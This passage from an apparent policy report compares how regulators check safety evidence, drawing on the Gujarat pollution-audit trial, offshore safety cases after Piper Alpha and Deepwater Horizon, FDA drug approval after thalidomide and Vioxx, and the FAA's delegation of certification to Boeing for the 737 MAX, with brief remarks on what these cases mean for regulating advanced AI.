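About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and it was clear only for water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also account for much of the average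 difference in pollution. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Duflo and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the regulator punished plants. It kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report. In the year before the trial, about one plant in ten had its electricity or water cut off as a penalty. Honest auditing would probably have much less effect where a regulator never acts on bad reports.

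The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. The changes may also depend on one another. An auditor on a generous flat fee could still take a bribe if nobody re-checked the work. Without random assignment, plants could choose their auditors, so even an auditor who faced re-checks would gain from a reputation for leniency.

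Private firms did the measuring throughout the trial, so it is good evidence that private testing can work when the company does not control the tester. But the researchers assigned the auditors, ran the fund and arranged the re-checks, and a permanent scheme would need a public body or another independent organisation to do this.

The trial also relied on a measurement that a second engineer could repeat at the same chimney ten days later, and on a legal limit to compare it with. Anyone who cites Gujarat to support private auditing of a less familiar danger, such as advanced AI, needs to explain what would serve as the second measurement. Independence helps much less if neither the auditor nor the re-checker knows what to measure.

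### More inspections or better-chosen ones

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports another experiment that the same researchers ran in Gujarat at the same time, on the regulator's own inspections. They doubled the inspection rate at one group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random instead of letting officials choose where to go. Compliance improved only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits that officials chose.

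The experiment changed both the number of visits and how plants were chosen, so the researchers built a model of the regulator's decisions to separate the two effects. They found that officials concentrated heavily on the plants they suspected. Half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those that officials expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In the researchers' simulations, inspections that officials assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. That figure depends on the model being roughly right, because the experiment did not directly compare the two kinds of inspection.

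Targeting can make inspections much more likely to reach the worst polluters. Suppose 5 out of 100 plants are far over the limit. A random visit has a 5 per cent chance of reaching one of them. If complaints and old readings let officials narrow the search to 20 plants that include all five, the chance rises to 25 per cent.

The timing of inspections matters less for factory emissions than for a fault that does harm within weeks. A factory without a working filter may pollute all year, so an agency can gain more by inspecting the right factory than by inspecting every factory twice as often.

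In Gujarat, the benefit of letting officials use their knowledge of the plants to choose which ones to inspect seems to have outweighed the risk that they would leave a favoured company alone. Their information was still poor, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A few random visits could help by reaching plants that nobody suspects. They would be even more useful for a new technology, where officials have little idea which companies are dangerous.

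Evidence from the United States is more favourable to inspections. Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Air Emissions*, found that plants cut their air emissions by 15 per cent on average after an inspection under the Clean Air Act. This was not an experiment, so part of the fall may have other causes. For example, if inspectors tend to visit when emissions are unusually high, some of the fall would have happened anyway. Plants in industries where cutting pollution is cheap responded more strongly, which suggests that inspections may need to be backed by larger penalties where it is expensive.

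## Oil and gas: fixed rules for known hazards, safety cases for the rest

Some hazards in oil and gas are as well understood as radio interference. Others arise only when several faults coincide on one site, and no laboratory can test for them in advance. Regulators therefore use different approaches within the industry, from prescribing a formula for the strength of a pipe to requiring operators to argue, in a document of several hundred pages, that a platform is safe.

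### Corrosion, pressure and digging

Buried steel pipes corrode, but running a low-voltage electric current through them, a treatment called cathodic protection, can prevent this. American and Canadian regulators require pipeline operators to install it. Because the treatment suits nearly every pipe and works in a wide range of soils and climates, letting each company find its own solution would gain little.

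Pressure is different because there are several good ways to stop a pipe from splitting. A designer can use stronger steel, a thicker wall or a narrower pipe. American rules for gas pipelines leave that choice open and give a formula for the highest pressure that a steel pipe's design allows:

P = (2St / D) × F × E × T

S is the stress at which the steel starts to deform permanently, t is the wall thickness and D is the outside diameter. F is a safety factor that falls from 0.72 in open country to 0.40 where tall buildings are common. E and T allow for weak seams and high temperatures, and both equal 1 for most modern pipe in ordinary conditions.

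Under the formula, a pipe 24 inches across with a wall 0.375 inches thick, made of steel that deforms at 52,000 pounds per square inch, can operate at a pressure of up to 1,170 pounds per square inch in open country and 650 among tall buildings. An operator who wants a higher pressure can buy thicker pipe. This performance standard is practical because engineers can calculate how steel behaves and anyone can read a pressure gauge.

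Digging is harder to control because the people who damage the pipe usually don't work for the pipeline company. Call systems, which let excavators find out where pipes are before they dig, are a proven remedy, so the US pipeline regulator requires every operator to take part in one. But a pipe under a ploughed field faces different dangers from one beside a building site, so each operator must also write a damage prevention plan for its own sites. The plan might include protective casing, patrols or more publicity. According to the National Academies, the regulator combines a prescriptive rule with a management-based one because the call system deals with only part of the problem.

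### Plans for faults that combine

In 2000 the same regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, began to require a much broader plan. It had found that many accidents involved mechanical failures, old damage, design errors and operators' mistakes acting together. Its "integrity management" rules require a company to identify the threats to its pipeline, rank them, decide how to inspect and repair the pipe, and measure whether the programme works. The rules first covered large oil pipelines that could affect sensitive areas. The regulator later extended them to long-distance gas pipelines and then, on the orders of Congress, to local gas networks.

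Local networks struggled most. About 600 of the roughly 1,500 in the United States serve fewer than 1,000 customers, and many have hardly any engineers. The regulator supported the development of software that generates a plan from a small operator's answers to questions about its pipes. It also gave state inspectors an 11-page checklist for verifying the documents, compared with a 132-page manual for inspecting large interstate gas pipelines. So a small company can generate a plan and have an inspector check it off without anyone thinking hard about the pipes.

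Large operators had problems too. Officials told the National Academies that many companies still used simplistic methods to assess risk. Investigators also found deficient plans when they examined three severe pipeline accidents, including a 2010 gas explosion in San Bruno, California, that killed eight people.

The Department of Transportation commissioned a review of the rules after San Bruno. In 2016 the review reported no clear evidence that they had improved safety as expected, particularly for long-distance gas pipelines. It attributed the safety gains to other rules, especially the requirement for damage prevention programmes. The National Academies did not check the review's statistics, which came with many qualifications. Still, the rules that appeared most successful dealt with a specific, familiar cause of accidents.

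The regulator has responded by making the integrity management rules more detailed, for example on how companies should validate their risk models. After major accidents, the public also tends to demand more prescriptive rules, even if the accident had causes that a list of required equipment would not have addressed.

### Piper Alpha

Offshore platforms are more likely than pipelines to suffer such combinations of faults. Workers extract and process flammable gas and oil under high pressure in a cramped space, often many miles from help. Several companies may share a platform, each with its own staff and procedures.

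Piper Alpha was a large platform in the British part of the North Sea. On 6 July 1988 one of its pumps was missing a safety valve, which workers had removed to check, and a metal disc covered the gap. The operators on duty did not know the valve was missing and started the pump. Gas leaked out and ignited. The fire burst the large pipes that carried gas to and from the platform, and the jets of burning gas destroyed it. The disaster killed 167 people.

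The public inquiry, led by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen, found failings in the handover between shifts and in the permit system meant to show staff which equipment was out of use, according to the Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*. Managers had also missed warning signs in the months and years before. Engineers understood valves and pumps well, but even with a rule requiring a valve, the operators would not have known that this one was missing.

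Fixed requirements for fire protection also failed. They called for fireproofing that would last one to two hours, but it lasted only minutes against the jets of burning gas.

Cullen published his report in November 1990, and the government accepted all 106 recommendations. He proposed replacing the detailed rules with a system of broad goals, modelled on the one Norway adopted after a rig capsized in 1980 and killed 123 people. Each operator would have to write a safety case. He also wanted a single regulator with specialist inspectors (Barrell 1992), and recommended moving responsibility from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

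Britain kept some fixed rules and a great deal of detailed guidance. For example, HSE advises that a platform should normally have enough enclosed lifeboat places for 150 per cent of the people on board, though an operator can do something else if it can justify it. Familiar dangers have their own rules, and safety cases cover the rest. In practice, operators often support their claim that a risk is under control by promising to follow an industry standard.

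### From argument to inspection

The operator first writes a safety case for each installation, consulting the workers' safety representatives. The safety case describes the installation and its management, identifies what could cause a major accident, estimates the risks and explains the measures against them. The aim is to make the risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which in British law means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes.

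HSE's specialists then look for weaknesses. They may question the calculations, ask for more evidence or object to a piece of equipment. When the system began, HSE sent its formal objections as "issue notes". A Level 1 note meant HSE would not accept the safety case until the company had resolved the problem, and a Level 2 note meant HSE might not.

By the end of March 1995, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had issued 13 Level 1 notes and 575 Level 2 notes, according to *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (HSE, 1995). In a sample of these notes, almost 45 per cent concerned engineering, about 40 per cent hazard and risk analysis, and the rest management. Some objections led to physical changes. The operator of one floating platform replaced six mooring lines, and a rig owner agreed to add heat protection along the route to the lifeboats.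 Another owner could not show that the risks to its workers were tolerable and would not commit to upgrading the rig. It withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain.

Once HSE accepts a safety case, the operator may run the installation but must meet the commitments in it. Inspectors use the safety case to decide what to examine on board. They usually announce their visits, which may last two or three days, and visit operators with poor records more often. The operator must review the safety case every five years and after significant changes.

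Requiring a safety case is a form of approval before use, but the company, rather than HSE, mostly decides how to analyse the danger and collects the results. HSE judges the results and can demand more. Its offshore division had about 125 people in the mid-2010s and reviewed roughly 100 safety cases a year. HSE charges operators for the time it spends on reviews.

### The United States after Deepwater Horizon

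The United States relied on detailed technical rules for longer. In April 2010 the crew of Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, lost control of a well. The explosion that followed killed 11 workers, and an estimated 5 million barrels of oil escaped. A presidential commission later said that hundreds of pages of technical requirements could not deal adequately with the risks of the industry's new technologies.

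The regulator at the time, the Minerals Management Service, had already seen part of the problem in its accident and inspection records, which suggested that the detailed rules did not ensure good communication with contractors or systematic analysis of hazards. It had proposed a management-based rule years before the explosion, but the rule was not issued until six months afterward.

One agency had both awarded drilling leases and enforced safety, which looked like a conflict of interest. The government gave the two jobs to separate agencies and doubled the safety budget. The new safety regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, requires operators to have a programme for analysing hazards, managing changes, training staff and investigating incidents.

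At first, companies could audit their own programmes. The bureau found that many adopted standard documents instead of writing ones that suited their operations, and it switched to third-party auditors. But it lacked the capacity to accredit them, so it delegated accreditation to the Center for Offshore Safety, part of the American Petroleum Institute, an industry organisation.

The new programme sits on top of the old technical rules, which still take up most of the inspectors' time. The National Academies' figures show how differently the two countries worked:

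| | United States, 2016 | United Kingdom, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Installations | About 2,100 platforms and 60 drilling rigs | About 300 production facilities and 20 mobile units |
| Specialist staff | About 120 inspectors and 130 engineers | About 125 people in the offshore division |
| Inspections | More than 20,000 | 135 planned inspections |
| Usual length | A few hours | Two or three days |
| Formal notices | Nearly 2,400 | 35 |

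At this rate, an American inspector would have to do about 170 inspections a year, which leaves little time to judge a company's hazard analysis. The number of notices is less informative, because British inspectors settle most problems without issuing one. They found more than 750 breaches through inspections and investigations in 2015.

Norway's regulator works even more closely with companies. It places teams of specialists at operators' onshore sites, where control rooms replicate those on the platforms. The teams meet regularly with operators' staff and check whether the operators are keeping their promises, which comes close to continuous supervision.

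The National Academies doubt that the United States could copy this approach, because US regulation is more adversarial and gives companies and others more chances to contest decisions. One drawback of close cooperation is that HSE does not publish safety cases, so outsiders cannot see which risks it agreed to tolerate.

### Evidence that safety cases work

In its 1995 evaluation, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) looked at 13 installations whose safety cases estimated the risk before and after planned improvements. The companies' estimates added up to about 4 deaths a year before the improvements and 1.19 afterwards, a fall of about 70 per cent.

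These are predictions from the companies' own calculations, and three old platforms account for 82 per cent of the fall. The Health and Safety Executive acknowledges that other laws, commercial decisions and the industry's own response to Piper Alpha probably contributed. Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations* reported that operators were on course to spend £750 million on safety by the end of 1990, more than two years before the safety case rules took effect.

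The starting figure is also suspiciously high. The 13 installations had about 8 per cent of the offshore workforce, so the same rate across the industry would mean 50 deaths a year, equivalent to a Piper Alpha every three or four years. Either these installations were unusually dangerous or the companies overstated the risk. HSE argues that many errors cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, but they do so only if the companies made similar errors in both estimates.

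In surveys for the same evaluation, 72 per cent of 1,102 workers said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing the risks. But almost one in four thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE, so the workers' confidence is weak evidence that the arguments in the safety cases were sound.

Accident records can't settle the matter either. Suppose an industry has one major disaster every 25 years on average. The chance of a decade without one is e^(−10/25), or about 67 per cent. If a new rule cuts the risk by 70 per cent, that chance rises to about 89 per cent. A decade without a disaster is likely in both cases, so it is only weak evidence that the rule works.

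International comparisons are also difficult. The United States averaged nearly four offshore deaths a year from 2009 to 2016, and the British sector about 0.7 from 2007 to 2015. But only the American figure includes helicopter crashes, and Deepwater Horizon accounts for about a third of the American deaths. The two industries also differ in their workforces, wells and weather.

Smaller incidents are more common than major accidents, so regulators use them as a substitute measure of risk. Norway combines gas leaks, fires, well-control problems and other incidents into a weighted index, and estimated in the mid-2010s that the risk of a major accident had halved in a decade. Tracking smaller incidents is useful if they share causes with major accidents. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* warns that the link may be too weak for an enforceable standard, though the data can still help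 companies and regulators see whether their efforts are working.

Better evidence for management-based rules comes from the regulation of ordinary pollution. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied laws on toxic chemicals that 14 American states adopted in the 1990s. The laws required plants to review their production processes and set their own goals and procedures for reducing risk. She compared changes at plants under these laws with changes at other plants, using several years of data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants nationwide.

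Plants under the laws cut the total weight of toxic chemicals they released by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to cut pollution at its source, for instance by changing a process. Comparing states with and without the laws separates the laws' effect from national trends better than a simple before-and-after comparison would. However, the study was not a randomised trial, and states that adopted the laws may have differed in other ways.

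A further weakness is that the data came from the plants' own reports. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which also found that pollution prevention programmes can affect toxic releases, points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

Bennear's study is good evidence that compulsory planning can change what companies do, but much weaker evidence that it prevents explosions. A plant manager can measure toxic releases every year and see whether a change has worked, while a platform manager may never learn whether a precaution prevented a disaster. The National Academies concluded in 2018 that there was a lack of systematic research on which types of rule work and under what conditions.

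### Paperwork and how to challenge it

Some people in the British offshore industry complained early on that safety cases had produced a lot of paperwork and no real improvement. A more serious criticism is that someone writing a safety case sets out to show that the system is safe, and may stop looking for reasons why it isn't.

The best-known example of a failed safety case comes from military aviation. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod Review (2009), an official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger of leaking fuel reaching a pipe carrying very hot air. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about thirty years. They treated the work as paperwork and left many hazards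 unresolved.

Defenders of safety cases reply that someone independent and competent has to be able to challenge them. The Nimrod lacked this protection because the Ministry of Defence both operated the aircraft and accepted its safety case, and the outside adviser that was supposed to check the work did not do so properly. HSE, by contrast, was separate from the oil companies and could stop a platform from operating.

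HSE raised 588 objections, so it did more than file the documents, though that number doesn't show how many dangers it missed. HSE also thinks companies do better analysis when they expect a specialist to question it, and that this may matter as much as the objections. One manager told the evaluation's researchers that the rules "forced us to go back to first principles".

Even a capable regulator needs standards or data to check a safety case against. HSE could tell two rig owners that a device for separating gas from drilling fluid failed to meet British standards, because those standards existed. It had more trouble with the models and data companies used to estimate risks such as a ship hitting a platform, and with fire and gas detection, which lacked meaningful performance standards. HSE could point out these gaps but had no better numbers of its own, and it left the problems for further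 work with the industry. A regulator of a newer technology would meet such gaps more often.

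## Medicines and aircraft: companies test under public rules

Makers of medicines and aircraft also produce most of the evidence about their own products, but they have less freedom than an oil company writing a safety case, because a regulator sets out in advance what they must show to get approval.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses its own staff to judge companies' evidence on new medicines, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the judging on its behalf. Both arrangements have failed badly, the FDA's with the painkiller Vioxx and the FAA's with the Boeing 737 MAX, but for different reasons.

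### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

In 1957 a West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies around the world, most visibly short or missing limbs.

Few of these babies were American, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, would not clear the drug for sale. Under a 1938 law, companies had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey kept objecting that the evidence was incomplete until news of the birth defects emerged in late 1961. Meanwhile, the company that wanted to sell thalidomide in the United States had given American doctors more than two million tablets to try on patients, without needing the FDA's permission.

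Congress closed both gaps in 1962. Since then, a company has needed the FDA's explicit approval to sell a drug and its permission to test one on people. It must also show through controlled studies that the drug works, as well as that it is safe.

Requiring proof that the drug worked would not have exposed thalidomide's danger, because thalidomide was an effective sedative. Trials that left out pregnant women would also have missed it. The law's lasting effect was to make companies run proper experiments and to give officials time to study the results.

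In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter regards this combination of compulsory experiments and a regulator's veto as the core of the system. Many governments require a business to get a licence or pay a fee before it opens, but not to run experiments. The FDA itself inspects most food without approving it before sale.

### From first trial to approval

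Suppose a company has developed a drug for high blood pressure. It tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then applies to test it on people. The FDA has 30 days to stop the trial if the risks look too high.

In Phase I, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to look for toxic effects and find a tolerable dose. In Phase II, they give it to as many as a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In Phase III, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in several thousand patients.

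Before Phase III, the company usually discusses its protocol, or plan for the trial, with the FDA and can ask for a written agreement on it. The protocol sets out who may take part, what dose they will get, what the researchers will compare the drug with, how many patients they need and how they will analyse the results. It also names a main outcome, such as the average fall in blood pressure after 12 weeks. Patients then receive either the drug or a placebo at random, and normally neither they nor their doctors know which.

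The company pays for the trials and collects the results. Its application to the FDA includes data on each individual patient, so the agency's statisticians can redo the analysis. This matters because summary figures can hide a lot. Suppose each group has 500 patients, and the company reports only on those who finished the trial:

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 500 | 500 |
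| Dropped out | 100 | 20 |
| Finished the trial | 400 | 480 |
| Finished and improved | 240 | 240 |
| Improved, as a share of those who finished | 60% | 50% |
| Improved, as a share of those who started | 48% | 48% |

The drug seems to beat the placebo by ten percentage points, but only because so many patients stopped taking it. The advantage disappears if a statistician counts everyone who dropped out as not having improved. An agency that received only the two percentages in the fifth row could not discover this. A regulator can have the power to approve drugs without redoing the statistics. The European Medicines Agency, for example, has traditionally relied more on companies' own analyses.

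FDA inspectors visit only a small share of the hospitals and clinics that ran the trials, usually those that recruited many patients or had unusual results. They compare the company's data with the patients' medical records, because reanalysing the data will not reveal that a doctor invented a patient. They also inspect factories.

If the FDA approves the drug, it also approves a label that states what the drug is for and its known risks.

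### Why the protocol matters

A company that chose its main outcome after seeing the results could make a useless drug look effective. Suppose it measures 20 unrelated outcomes, and each has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to improve by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. If the company has to name one outcome beforehand, the chance falls to 5 per cent. If the drug must succeed on that outcome in two separate trials, the chance falls to 0.25 per cent, or 1 in 400.

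The protocol therefore makes the company's evidence more trustworthy even though the company still collects it. A public body has helped devise the test, and anyone who has the protocol can see whether the company departed from it. The FDA also knows which trials are under way and, according to Carpenter, observes them and their results on roughly the same schedule as the company, though in less detail. This makes it much harder for a company to leave out a failed trial than it was for the machine maker in the earlier example, who could leave out five failures because nobody else knew about them.

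Companies also have a commercial reason to cooperate. Carpenter points out that drug companies make more money from new products than from old ones, partly because of patents. Even a very profitable company needs the FDA to approve its next drug, so it has a lot to lose if officials stop trusting it. The FDA usually wants more evidence than a company would need to convince itself, so companies run more experiments than they otherwise would. These experiments account for most of the system's cost, and Carpenter takes no position on whether that cost is worth paying.

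An agreed protocol can still specify a poor test. For example, a trial might measure only whether a drug lowers blood pressure, because that is easy to measure. But patients take the drug to avoid strokes and heart attacks, and it could lower blood pressure without preventing them.

The method also requires a product with a defined use, because a trial in adults with high blood pressure provides little evidence about children or people with another disease. Researchers must be able to measure an outcome within a reasonable time. They also need a comparison group, since many patients get better or worse without treatment.

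Carpenter adds that the regulator must be able to identify the product and its maker, and must know roughly what could go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so researchers have developed standard measurements of liver damage and estimates of how likely it is. New drugs can still have unexpected effects, but regulators generally know which harms to check for. Carpenter doubts that frontier AI meets these conditions, which complicates proposals to require approval before an AI model's release.

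### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. Merck sold it mainly to people with arthritis, as a drug less likely to cause stomach bleeding than older painkillers. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, after a trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. By then around 20 million Americans had taken it.

That trial tested whether Vioxx was better than a placebo at stopping bowel growths from returning in about 2,600 people. Over about three years, 46 people on Vioxx had a heart attack, a stroke or another problem caused by a blood clot, compared with 26 on the placebo. The yearly rates were 1.5 cases per 100 people on Vioxx and 0.78 per 100 on the placebo.

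Trials before approval are often too short to detect such a difference. At the same rates, a three-month trial with 1,000 people in each group would produce about four cases on Vioxx and two on the placebo, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The extra risk still mattered, because when millions of people take a drug, even a very small increase in risk can lead to thousands of injuries.

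An earlier trial had given reason for concern. In 2000 Merck reported on about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, half of whom took Vioxx and half the older painkiller naproxen. There were 20 heart attacks in the Vioxx group and 4 in the naproxen group. Merck suggested that naproxen had prevented heart attacks, rather than that Vioxx had caused them. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show which explanation was right.

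The article that presented this trial to doctors included only 17 of the 20 heart attacks. The researchers later said that the other three occurred after the cut-off date for the analysis. The FDA had all 20 in its files, which is a good argument for giving the regulator the full data. But even with that data, the FDA and Merck took until April 2002 to agree on a stronger label warning, partly because the agency had no power to order one.

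Doctors can report suspected side effects to the FDA, but these reports are a poor way to detect an increase in a condition that is already common. Thalidomide caused birth defects that were otherwise so rare that doctors noticed after a few cases. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who sees one has little reason to blame a painkiller. Finding the extra cases requires a comparison group, either in a trial or in a large set of medical records.

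In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to require new safety studies and label changes after a drug is approved, and told it to build a system for searching medical records. The law lets the agency keep collecting evidence while a drug is in use. The FDA can also take a drug off the market, though by then many patients may have been harmed.

### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

Aircraft go through several approvals. A type certificate confirms that a design meets the FAA's safety rules. A production certificate confirms that the manufacturer can build that design reliably, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to fly.

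Manufacturers do the tests and calculations for all of these. The FAA can also let a manufacturer's employees decide whether the results comply with the rules, under a system called Organization Designation Authorization. At Boeing, these employees work in a separate unit. Boeing pays them, but they legally represent the FAA, which supervises the unit and chooses which decisions to delegate. The equivalent for medicines would be a unit inside Merck that approved Merck's trial results on behalf of the FDA.

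The delegated share can be very large. By 2016, Boeing's staff were handling 87 per cent of the certification work on the 737 MAX, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Three years earlier, they were handling about a third, according to a watchdog's charts cited in *Investigation Shows Early Deception by Boeing on 737 Max* by the aviation journalist Christine Negroni.

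The MAX also had an easier route to approval because it was a new version of an old aircraft. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth model derived from it. Boeing therefore applied for an amended certificate, for which the FAA mainly reviews what has changed. The MAX didn't have to meet every rule introduced since 1967.

### The software's path through certification

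The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing addressed this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

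The fullest account of what happened next is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records. Democratic staff wrote it, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Much of the report's detail comes from Boeing's own emails and test records.

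Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, the pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will react within four seconds. In 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to react in a flight simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". At least four of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this test. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency, though no rule required Boeing to share the result.

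In June 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. They feared that presenting it as a new function would mean more certification work and more pilot training, so they planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee representing the FAA agreed. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines the expense of simulator training. It never classified MCAS as critical to safety, a classification that would have drawn more attention from the FAA.

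Another of these representatives asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. In 2016 a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data and about pilots' ability to cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing did not properly address these concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.

In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign of MCAS that let it move the tail further at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

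The FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself. Late in the process it delegated the final approval to Boeing, according to Insurance Journal (2020), which cited a timeline by the department's inspector general (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020). Boeing's staff therefore devised the tests, collected the results and judged them, while the FAA knew the system mainly through their descriptions.

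The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta set off MCAS more than 20 times. The pilots tried to counteract it but lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On the same aircraft's previous flight, a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit had worked out which switches cut power to the tail control, but the captain did not record this in the maintenance log. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

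### What the investigations found

The investigations broadly agree that the FAA did not understand MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the report of an international panel that included several foreign regulators, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was not involved enough to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) says the panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who represented the FAA.

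In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation OIG found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not give its staff enough independence. These problems are more worrying than a breach of the rules, because better compliance alone would not have prevented them.

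In a 2016 Boeing survey of these staff, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also described cases where FAA managers had overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing, and called this regulatory capture. Delegation therefore wasn't the only problem, since an agency reluctant to contradict a company may do little better if it judges the evidence itself.

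The FAA's own review (2022) lists seven safety issues with the MAX, including reliance on one sensor, repeated commands from MCAS and the way crews had to recognise and respond to a fault.

Investigators disagree about whether Boeing should have had to apply for a completely new certificate. Experts told a committee set up by the Department of Transportation that a new certificate would not have led to closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft. The House investigators thought it might have, because engineers would have had to look at how MCAS affected the whole aircraft and its crew. A Boeing engineer who worked on the MAX also rejected the experts' view.

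### New rules and a missing panel

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. Two of its rules address what went wrong with MCAS. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will behave before it lets a manufacturer's staff approve a critical design feature.

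In 2019 the FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for finished MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the larger 787 because of production faults. In 2023, FAA officials tried to return this work to Boeing. According to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, the inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for doing so and had relied on only three inspections for the 787.

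In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Boeing factory workers had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. The FAA limited production to 38 MAX aircraft a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*.

The FAA says Boeing lost the power to issue these certificates more than four years before this accident, although Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) describes the loss as a response to it. By the FAA's account, then, its own inspectors were responsible for the certificate of the aircraft that lost its panel. Their final check did not catch the fault because inspectors could not see behind the cabin wall of a finished aircraft, and Boeing had no record that anyone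 had opened the panel. Someone would have had to check the work as it was being done.

The FAA has since returned the task to Boeing in stages. In May 2025 it gave Boeing a three-year renewal of its general authority to do delegated work. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). Since 20 July 2026, Boeing has again issued all certificates for the MAX and the 787. The FAA (2026) based this decision on eight months of data, in which production quality appeared comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates.

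Alternating weeks between Boeing's inspectors and the FAA's is a sensible way to compare them, since both see aircraft from the same factories. It can show whether Boeing's staff are more lenient, at least while they know that the agency is comparing them, but it can't reveal faults that both groups overlook, such as missing bolts behind a wall.

Boeing's regained authority covers finished aircraft but not the approval of new designs. When the FAA approved a smaller version, the MAX 7, on 3 August 2026, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and other novel or critical areas (FAA, 2026). FAA inspectors also remain at Boeing's factories. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021 are still open, including one to update the rules on adding new technology to old designs.

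### Who judges the evidence

The FDA and the FAA both rely on companies to run tests, but the FDA still judges the results itself. It saw the heart attacks in the Vioxx trial and could question Merck's explanation, though it was slow to get the label changed. The FAA could not question the ten-second MCAS test because nobody had told the agency about it.

A system like the FDA's would probably have revealed that result. If Boeing and the FAA had agreed beforehand to measure how quickly unprepared pilots respond when MCAS activates by mistake, Boeing would have had to report the test as a failure. But the FAA would have needed to know enough about MCAS to ask for the measurement, and it would have had to protect the test from interference. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the simulator tests of pilots' reactions that the FAA ran after the crashes.

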